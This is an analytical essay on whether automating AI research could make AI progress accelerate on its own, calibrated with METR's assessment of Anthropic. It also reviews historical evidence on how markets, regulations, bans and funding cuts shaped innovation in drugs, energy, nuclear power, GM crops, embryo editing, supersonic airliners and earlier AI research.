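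$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

In this model, capability $C$ stops rising at $T^2$ once algorithms have overtaken compute, however clever the researchers are. But if laboratories favoured large-scale algorithms only because compute was growing, a compute shortage would redirect their research towards smaller-scale ones, as a lack of chips already does to some extent in academic groups. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect, known as directed technical change, for future work, so their estimates apply to research as currently directed.

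Rules about how AI can be used can affect innovation by changing the size of the market. If a government banned AI in hospitals, the potential reward for developing medical AI would fall, and a laboratory might move its researchers from medical AI to AI for programming.

### When AI joins the research staff

In Jones's model, growth is limited by how fast the supply of researchers can grow. If AI systems can do research, that supply no longer depends on births and schooling. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that when AI can substitute for workers, a richer economy can buy more AI workers. In standard research-based models, the extra workers and extra ideas then reinforce each other until growth accelerates.

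*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general theory. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better technology speeds up research directly, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback loop are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point where the model's output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would become very fast until something outside the model stopped it.

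In an essay on the mathematics of such explosions, Toby Ord argues that growth towards a singularity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He adds that these models tend to neglect how long each cycle of the loop takes. A strong loop does much less in a decade if each cycle takes five years than if it takes three months.

### The loop inside the laboratory

Cunningham and colleagues apply the theory to AI laboratories. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of capability keeps rising as capability rises, even when outside inputs such as human staff and training compute stay fixed. Inside the laboratory, this requires

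$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\substack{\text{response of research}\\ \text{effort to capability}}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\substack{\text{response of capability}\\ \text{to efficiency}}} > 1$$

where $R$ is total research effort by people, AI systems and experimental compute together. The return to research comes from the Jones equation, and Cunningham and colleagues measure it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. The second part is the extra research effort that a laboratory gets from a more capable model. The third is the extra capability that it gets from better algorithms.

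| Part of the condition | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year |
| Research effort gained per index point | 0.09 | Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work |
| Index points gained per unit of log efficiency | 6.5 | Slope of the Epoch index against training compute |
| Product | about 0.59 | Below the threshold of 1 |

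Suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms 1% more efficient. Its next model scores about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each index point adds 9% to research effort, effort rises by about 0.59%. With a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency rises by the same 0.59%, which leads to a further gain of about 0.34%, and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last, so the loop speeds up progress but doesn't sustain an acceleration. For the loop to sustain one by itself, each index point would have to add about 15% to research effort.

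The middle value, a 9% gain per index point, is the least certain. Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and models had improved by about 16 index points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only labour, which is just one input to research. Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, four times the labour with the same compute gives only 2.1 times the progress. This lowers the gain per point to about 5% and the product to about 0.3.

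Other uncertainties push the product up. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful in research, so a further point today is probably worth more. The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the product about 1.2, above the threshold. The method also assumes steady growth, and AI that does research is a reason to expect that to change. The calibration is therefore consistent with either a loop that fades quickly or one that already sustains itself, though the central figure for the product is below 1.

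Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain an acceleration makes setbacks larger. The visa rule in the earlier example set progress back five weeks. Worse algorithms also make for weaker AI researchers, who then find fewer improvements. With a loop of 0.59, each round of losses is 0.59 times the one before, so the total is $1/(1-0.59)$, or 2.4 times the initial loss. If efficiency was still tripling every year, the eventual delay would be about twelve weeks.

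### The loops through the economy

The calculation so far holds compute fixed. In practice, better AI earns money, and the money buys compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this helps. More training compute and better data improve the next model even if nobody finds a better algorithm. More experimental and inference compute help researchers, human or artificial, to find better algorithms. Adding both to the condition gives

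$$0.59 + \text{training compute and data} + \text{research compute} > 1$$

The economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.41, but Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated them. Estimating them would require five more elasticities, including how much a company's budget responds to the capability of its models, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

A rough calculation gives some sense of the size required. Suppose that compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, that money goes into new compute in proportion to the budget, and that extra data adds nothing. If a one-point gain on the index raises the budget by a fraction $y$, the two loops together contribute

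$$6.5\,y + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\times 6.5\right) y \approx 10.8\,y$$

and the condition holds if $y$ is above about 4%. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which comes to more than 4% per point at any recent pace of progress. But not all of that growth is due to better models, since customers also find new uses for the ones they have. And although one company can buy more chips without affecting their price, all of them together cannot. Laboratories also spend largely what investors expect them to earn later, so a change of mood among investors could weaken the loop while revenue was still rising.

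The economic loops may therefore be strong, but they are slow. A software improvement can be in use within days, whereas a data centre needs land, power and years of building. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. These odds are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The loops with the best odds also depend most on factories, permits and paying customers, so they are the most exposed to events that might disrupt these.

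The two kinds of loop also need different abilities. A model can be excellent at optimising training code but of little use to a hospital or a law firm. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to do the first kind of work narrow and the ability to do the second broad. If AI research improved only narrow abilities, algorithmic progress could speed up without revenue growing faster, and investors willing to wait for returns would have to fund any additional compute.

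### METR's evidence from Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covered mid-August to late October 2026, is the most direct evidence so far on the loop inside a laboratory. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

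With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Given the lower figure, the whole frontier may not have doubled its pace. METR's figures also cover only well-specified tasks, which are closer to the narrow abilities than to the broad ones.

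METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

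The assessment suggests that an extra index point now adds more than the long-run average of 9% to research effort. Davidson raised his estimate of this link the most, because a moderate gain in capability had brought a large gain in research labour, and he raised his estimate of the return to research only slightly. METR did not publish a figure for either link, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's loop has passed 1. A doubled pace does not settle this, because a loop below 1 can also speed up progress while models improve and staff and compute keep growing.

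The acceleration may itself trigger rules. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. What happens after a crossing depends on Anthropic, but this is one way faster progress could lead to a response that slows it.

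### Less need for customers, but not for compute

The stronger the internal loop, the less the economic loops need to contribute. If each index point added 14% to research effort instead of 9%, the internal loop would be worth about 0.91 and the economic loops would need to contribute only 0.09, so a fall in sales would be less likely to end the acceleration. If the internal loop were worth more than 1, progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute, as long as the elasticities held and the laboratory could keep its existing chips running.

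Improvements in AI might speed up research less over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, so the slowest ones hold up the rest. In this model, a 1% improvement in the machines that do some of these tasks raises the rate of progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. If that share is 20%, machines that are 10% better speed up research by about 2%. As the machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend less on their tasks and more on the remaining ones, so their share falls and further improvements have less effect.

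The limit can be low. Suppose that machines do half the tasks at the same cost as people and then become infinitely good at them. If no task can substitute for another, progress on a fixed budget only doubles, because the laboratory can only move the money it saves to the other half. With somewhat weaker bottlenecks (Jones's parameter $\theta = -1$), progress quadruples. Larger gains require machines to take over more of the tasks. METR's 2026 experiment is consistent with this. AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

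For AI research, the remaining tasks include experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli argues that when a lab's researchers become more productive, the lab has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more research compute, because ideas are of little use until they are tested. After accounting for this, he estimates that AI itself contributed less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experimental compute can grow faster while training runs grow at their usual rate. Tadepalli's estimate is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on published figures for its compute purchases. If he is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

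## How strongly has innovation responded to markets and rules in other industries?

Economic theory predicts that firms do more research when they expect to earn more from it, but not how much more. The response is hard to measure because a good invention enlarges its own market. A drug that works sells well, so sales and innovation would rise together even if sales had no effect on research. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, which are events that change one influence on innovation for reasons unrelated to the technology.

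### Larger markets

The ageing of the American baby boomers, the large generation born after the Second World War, was one such event. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used it to study 33 categories of prescription drugs between 1970 and 2000. They estimated what share of its income each age group spent on each category in the late 1990s, then held those shares fixed and calculated how shifts in population and income would have changed the size of each market. New drugs affect actual sales but can hardly affect this measure of potential market size.

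When the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4%. Sales also seem to rise by about 4%, so innovation was roughly proportional to sales. Drugs took 10 to 15 years to develop, yet approvals followed the current size of the market, which suggests that companies had anticipated the demographic change.

The result has weaknesses. When Acemoglu and Linn allowed each major class of drugs its own time trend, the estimate stayed about the same size but lost its statistical significance, because populations age so steadily that the effect of aging is hard to separate from a trend. They also found no significant link between the size of the US market and patents. More importantly, their method removes anything that affects all categories at once, so it can't show whether larger markets sped up innovation overall. It shows that growing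 markets attracted a larger share of new drugs, which would also happen if companies only moved a fixed research budget between categories.

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, comes closer to measuring a change in the total. She studied three US policies that made vaccines more profitable:

- In 1986, Congress created a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits.
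- In 1991, federal health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants.
- In 1993, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccines.

Finkelstein compared six diseases or groups of diseases affected by the policies with 26 others from 1983 to 1999. Each affected disease had averaged 0.5 clinical trials a year, and the policies added about 1.2 more a year. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until the end of the data. Approvals of new vaccines rose only after seven years or more. For each extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research and development.

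Trials for the other 26 diseases did not fall, so companies do not seem to have diverted money from them. Finkelstein argued that trials mainly require funding and volunteers, both of which the industry could find. But she detected no increase in animal testing or patents, the earlier stages of research. The policies may have encouraged companies to test ideas they already had without producing many new ones, though her estimates for the early stages are too imprecise to settle this.

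### Higher prices

Events in the oil market made energy much more expensive in the 1970s, and inventors responded within a year or two. American inventors filed 10 successful applications for solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied US patents in 11 energy technologies from 1970 to 1994. He found that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased these technologies' share of all patents by about 3.4%, and that more than half of this effect occurred within five years.

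Ley, Stucki and Woerter later studied 18 wealthy countries over 30 years and also found that higher energy prices increased green innovation. A 10% rise in prices increased the number of green innovations by 3.4% and their ratio to other innovations by 4.8%. Together, these figures imply that other innovations fell by about 1%, though the figures come from separate estimates. Part of the response was therefore probably a shift from other innovation to green innovation. We can't tell from Popp's study whether total innovation rose, because he measured energy patents as a share of all patents.

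The burst of energy patents also ended early. Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that inventors had used up the best opportunities, and he found that later energy patents were less likely to be cited by other inventors. He controlled for this with a measure of the useful knowledge available in each field. When he replaced that measure with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce innovation instead of increasing it.

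In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) examined the energy efficiency of household appliances such as air conditioners and water heaters. They linked a quarter to a half of the improvement over two decades to rising energy prices. Minimum efficiency standards also helped, but a sizeable part appeared to be independent of both prices and standards.

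### Rules that discourage innovation and rules that redirect it

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Successful innovation makes a company grow, so a company with 49 employees has a reason to avoid innovating. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that unusually few companies just below the threshold were innovating. ITIF (2021), an American technology policy think tank, reported that an earlier draft of the study covered more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007.

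Companies just below the threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how companies responded when their export markets grew. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. Aghion and colleagues estimated the effect on the whole economy using a model of how companies grow and compete. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

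The 5.7% estimate depends on the model, while the evidence for the dip near the threshold is more direct. The loss was confined to incremental patents. A company that will cross the threshold anyway has a reason to attempt an innovation big enough to justify the cost. Other research on labour law is mixed. Some studies that Aghion and colleagues cite found that protection against dismissal increased innovation, possibly because secure employees are more willing to put effort into new ideas.

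Regulation can also create a market for inventions. The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules can stimulate innovation, an idea now called the Porter hypothesis. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal power stations to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. In *Lessons From Patents* (2003), Popp reports that inventors in this period made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution, since nobody gained by exceeding 90%.

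The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable pollution permits, which let companies choose how to cut emissions and rewarded them for larger cuts. The number of scrubber patents fell, but new inventions began to make scrubbers remove more pollution, so a count of patents alone would be misleading. In 1995, power companies installed 11 new scrubber units that removed at least 95% of the pollution. This comparison covers one technology before and after a single law, and other things changed at the same time.

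Broader evidence for the Porter hypothesis is weaker. Popp reports that Jaffe and Palmer, in a 1997 comparison of US industries, found that a 10% rise in spending on pollution control was associated with 1.5% more research and development, but found no corresponding effect on patents.

### Does technology improve with time or with production?

Patents and clinical trials measure inventive activity, but not how fast a technology improves. Two simple rules describe the rate of improvement. Under the general form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If Moore's law describes the cause of progress, a subsidy or a ban does not change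 the cost on a given date, but if Wright's law does, anything that changes production also changes the rate of progress.

Write $c$ for cost, $t$ for time and $Z$ for cumulative production:

$$\text{Moore: } c = k\,e^{-mt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c = k'\,Z^{-b}$$

Suppose that annual production $Q$ has always grown at a constant rate $g$, so that $Q = Q_0e^{gt}$. Cumulative production is the sum of all past output:

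$$Z = \int_{-\infty}^{t} Q_0e^{gs}\,ds = \frac{Q_0}{g}\,e^{gt}$$

It grows at the same rate $g$. Wright's law then becomes

$$c = k'\left(\frac{Q_0}{g}\right)^{-b} e^{-bgt}$$

This is Moore's law with $m = bg$. Data from a period of steady growth cannot show which law holds, for the same reason that OpenAI's records cannot separate the effect of compute from that of time.

Both causes may also operate together. If cost falls at a rate $a$ for reasons unrelated to production, the total rate of decline is $a + bg$. Suppose cost falls by 10% a year while production grows by 20%. The data fit equally well with $a = 10\%$ and $b = 0$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, or any mixture in between. If a new rule halved the growth of production, cost would still fall by 10% a year in the first case but eventually by only 5% in the second.

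In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on historical data for 62 technologies. They used only the data available at various past dates to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially.

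Cheaper products also sell more, which can make production look like the cause of falling costs when it is the result. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out a model of this problem by the economist William Nordhaus. Let demand grow at a rate $d$ for outside reasons and rise by $\epsilon$ percent whenever cost falls by 1%. Anyone who plots the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative production will then find a downward slope of

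$$\frac{a + bd}{a\epsilon + d}$$

If production experience has no effect ($b = 0$), $a$ and $d$ are both 5%, and $\epsilon$ is 1, then the slope is 0.5 and cost appears to fall by 29% with every doubling of production. A government that paid for extra production because of this evidence would get no reduction in cost.

### The wartime evidence

American arms production in the Second World War avoids much of this difficulty. Demand depended on the fighting far more than on prices, and US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Production then levelled off and fell, so cumulative production no longer grew at a steady rate. For example, Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply. Labour hours per car kept falling, roughly in step with growth in the total number built.

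Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated how much of each month's fall in cost was associated with growth in cumulative production and how much with the passage of time.

| Data | Fall in cost when cumulative production doubles | Share of total fall that went with time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
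| Army contract prices, seven series | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and an independent time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that split applied elsewhere, halving the growth rate of cumulative production would slow cost declines by about a quarter.

The estimates vary widely between products, and the effect of experience on contract prices is not statistically significant. It disappears when each series has its own time trend, although the margin of error is then large. The results also depend on how much each industry had produced before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate, but the time trend's share stayed below about 70% under any plausible assumption.

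The time trend may itself depend on the war. It includes anything that made all products cheaper at a similar pace, such as wartime research and new machinery. Lafond and colleagues could not separate these causes because they had no monthly data on research spending for individual products. The trend might have been slower in peacetime, so the study may understate how much progress responded to events.

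### Which estimates could apply to frontier AI?

Finkelstein's vaccine study is probably the closest match to frontier AI. Vaccine makers, like frontier laboratories, pay large fixed costs before they can sell anything, and they changed their spending on the expensive last stage of development within about a year. A change in expected revenue could therefore plausibly affect the size of training runs before it affected the supply of new ideas. The figure of 6 cents per dollar does not apply to AI, because frontier laboratories rely on investors and spend a far larger share of their revenue on development. Her argument that extra projects did not displace others is also weaker for AI, because chips and experienced researchers are scarce and some of any new money would go to higher chip prices and salaries.

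Acemoglu and Linn's finding that companies respond to the markets they expect should apply to AI, where investors are paying for expected sales. The timing of the response they found is less useful for AI, because nobody can predict demand for AI as confidently as drug companies could predict the number of 60-year-olds decades ahead.

The energy studies support the expectation that higher prices for chips or electricity would push research towards using less of them. But the studies are a poor guide to how quickly AI research would respond. The inventors Popp studied took five years to complete somewhat over half of their response, and at a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would double more than eight times in that period. AI researchers can test an idea in days or weeks, so they would probably respond sooner, but studies of energy patents cannot establish how much sooner.

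The French estimate of 5.7% is the hardest to apply to frontier AI. It reflects the combined choices of many thousands of companies, most of them far from the technological frontier, while the pace of frontier AI depends on the best result from a handful of developers. A legal threshold for training compute might lead some developers to stay just below it, as French companies did at 50 employees. But a leading laboratory might lose its place at the frontier by doing so, so it has a much stronger reason to cross the threshold and accept the rule's requirements. The scrubber example is more relevant to how such a rule is written. Requiring a particular safety technique would reward developers for making it cheaper, while requiring a result would reward them for making the technique work better.

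The equal split between experience and time should not be applied to frontier capability, because wartime factories made large numbers of nearly fixed designs, which is more like serving an existing AI model than developing a new one. The method is more useful than the estimated split, but Lafond and colleagues could separate the effects of experience and time only because production stopped growing exponentially. A comparable estimate for AI would need a similarly sharp break in the growth of compute.

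## What did accidents, bans and funding cuts do to other technologies?

Studies of drugs, energy and wartime factories measure how innovation responds to changes in demand, prices and rules. They are less useful for predicting what happens when a government bans a technology, the public turns against it or its funders give up. Some technological determinists think even these events matter little, because technologies arrive soon after they become possible, whatever societies decide.

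Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this view to AI. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and argue that bans "only delay the inevitable". For example, they estimate that enough computation to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and it ends with a job advertisement, so they have a stake in the conclusion. However, their main evidence is much older than the company.

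### Simultaneous invention

If two people make the same invention at about the same time, stopping one of them would hardly delay it. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises a 1922 paper in which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases.

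Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, and found more than one plausible effort for 105 of them and more than one success or near-success for 72. Ordinary discoveries are duplicated much less often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* put the chance that another team makes a typical scientific discovery at the same time at 2–3%. If that were also the yearly chance of someone else finding an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody found it within 20 years would be 54–67%. At 10% a year, which may be closer to the truth for important ideas, it would be 12%.

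Simultaneous invention may also be getting rarer. In the nineteenth century, up to one in twenty US patents led to an official dispute over who invented something first. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that this rate has since fallen by 98% and argues that inventors now work on less similar ideas. Frontier AI is probably an exception, since several laboratories are openly trying to build the same thing.

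The evidence for determinism has two gaps. First, we can learn little from it about delays of a few years. In a follow-up, *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each invention first became possible. Of the 166 inventions Claude could date, 90% appeared within 50 years of when they would have been straightforward. Of those invented after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years. These are a model's guesses, but even if they are right, a ten-year delay is long in AI.

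The other gap is that simultaneous inventors usually live under similar conditions. Bell and Gray had the same patent system and the same potential customers, so their race shows that the telephone did not depend on either man, but not what would have happened if Congress had banned telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought discoveries became "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge had accumulated and enough investigators were paying attention to the problem. Bans and funding cuts affect the second condition. Clancy describes a case where attention differed. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a type that Soviet researchers, largely cut off from the West, had studied extensively.

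### The case for restraint

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that societies often hold back valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Progress can also stall when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

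In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers nuclear power, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering to limit global warming might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, yet scientists and activists have prevented most research on it.

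Barnett and colleagues reply that these are weak tests, because coal and gas can replace nuclear power and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that a technology with quick and overwhelming benefits would be harder to give up. They concede that even then delay may be possible, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a society can give up a technology for good, which matters less for the pace of AI than how long a delay lasts.

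### Nuclear power

American orders for nuclear reactors collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people blame for the end of reactor building in the United States. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. The accident, a partial meltdown at a plant in Pennsylvania, happened on 28 March 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

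Slower growth in demand explains much of this. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to 2–3%, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned.

Costs had also started to rise. According to AI Impacts, the cost of new nuclear capacity at first fell in line with Wright's law. The decline stopped around 1970, nine years before the accident. Regulation and public opposition made plants more expensive, so utilities built fewer and engineers had fewer chances to learn. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold.

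It is hard to assign a figure like that to regulation alone, because new rules lengthened construction just as interest rates were rising. Suppose that a utility spends money evenly during construction and pays interest on it until the plant opens:

| Construction time | Interest adds, at 5% a year | Interest adds, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 30% |
| 12 years | 37% | 93% |

Higher interest alone adds 16 percentage points and slower construction alone adds 23, but together they add 79. The extra 40 points come from the combination, so there is no single correct way to divide them between the regulator and the central bank. The Federal Reserve's main interest rate came close to 20% in 1981, when many utilities were still paying for plants they had begun in the 1970s.

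The slump began before the accident, but the accident made it worse and probably turned it into a much longer stop. Regulators required expensive changes to unfinished plants, and utilities cancelled dozens more. The accident also gave opponents an example they still cite. The first American reactors both ordered and completed after the accident opened at Vogtle, in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024.

France faced the same oil shock, but in 1974 its government decided to build reactors as fast as it could. They used a design that a French company had licensed from the American firm Westinghouse. By 1990 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. South Korea opened its first commercial reactor in 1978 and kept building, and its reported construction costs fell as it repeated standard designs. Both countries had a state-owned utility and few fossil fuels of their own.

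Worldwide, nuclear output nearly tripled during the 1980s as countries finished plants they had already started. Its share of the world's electricity then peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and fell to about 9% by the early 2020s. The slowdown was lasting, and it had other causes too, including the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and cheap natural gas. It appeared in orders almost at once but took more than a decade to appear in output.

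### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) maize and soybeans on a large scale in 1996. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let member states ban cultivation, which more than half of them did. By 2019, farmers worldwide were growing GM crops on about 190 million hectares, roughly 0.1 million of them in Europe.

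Europe's resistance to GM crops mainly moved the most advanced work elsewhere. The leading companies were already selling to farmers in North and South America, and European livestock ate imported GM soya. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

Wheat is the exception. In 2004 Monsanto, then the leading GM seed company, gave up plans to sell a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller. North American farmers feared that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse their exports. In 2020 Argentina became the first country to approve a GM wheat for cultivation, but it held back full commercial sales until Brazil, its main customer, agreed to accept the wheat. Importers therefore delayed GM wheat by at least sixteen years in countries where they had no power to ban it. They could do this because grain traders struggle to keep GM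 and ordinary wheat apart and because farmers had other wheat to grow.

Nobody knows how many other crops companies never tried to develop because the European market was closed. There were probably some, since drug companies respond strongly to the size of their markets and crop companies likely do too.

### Human cloning and embryo editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning people, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. No one is known to have cloned a person. Technical difficulty is part of the reason, because few doctors would implant cloned embryos in many women to get one or two births, even where it was legal. When scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018, they had implanted embryos in 21 surrogate mothers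 to get two live births from fetal cells.

Embryo editing is a better test because it was technically easier. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He used CRISPR, a tool that was then six years old. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and nobody else announced such a birth in the following six years. Grace points out that many countries hold back from editing embryos without an explicit agreement to do so.

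The inputs for editing embryos were widely available, since CRISPR is cheap and thousands of fertility clinics can handle embryos. Control instead relied on deterring people, who risked their careers, their medical licences and sometimes prison. Related work could continue. In 2023, British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, which edits a patient's blood-forming cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the changes. The most profitable uses of CRISPR therefore went ahead, while researchers gave up embryo editing, which had few buyers and no early military or economic value.

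### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s, the United States, the Soviet Union, and Britain and France jointly were developing airliners that could fly faster than sound. Congress stopped funding the American one in 1971, after a campaign about cost, noise and damage to the atmosphere. Two years later, US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde, the British-French aircraft, entered service in 1976. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 ever carried paying passengers, all for British Airways and Air France.

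Besides the ban, Concorde had the problem of using several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, three months before the ban and nine months before the oil shock. But regulators had proposed the ban in 1970, so the airlines had probably taken it into account. The crash of an Air France Concorde in July 2000, which killed 113 people, came long after airlines had decided not to buy more. British Airways and Air France retired the aircraft in 2003.

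No supersonic airliner has carried passengers since then, so the top speed of passenger flight has fallen. Military aircraft kept flying at supersonic speeds, which shows that the knowledge survived and that civil aircraft lacked a market. The ban may have lengthened the gap because it limited speed rather than noise, which gave companies little reason to design quieter aircraft. In January 2025, the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. Five months later, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

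### The AI winters

AI has lost funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. He argued that its methods worked on toy problems but failed on real ones, which involve far more possibilities. The council then limited its support to a few universities. The American defence research agency, DARPA, also cut funding for open-ended AI research in the mid-1970s.

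Britain changed course in 1983, when the government launched a £350 million computing programme in response to a Japanese one. By then some of its researchers had left. Geoffrey Hinton, who had trained at Edinburgh, struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to California in the late 1970s. His work there led to the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, which laboratories still use to train neural networks. Britain's loss was lasting, but some of the work continued abroad and still contributed to worldwide progress.

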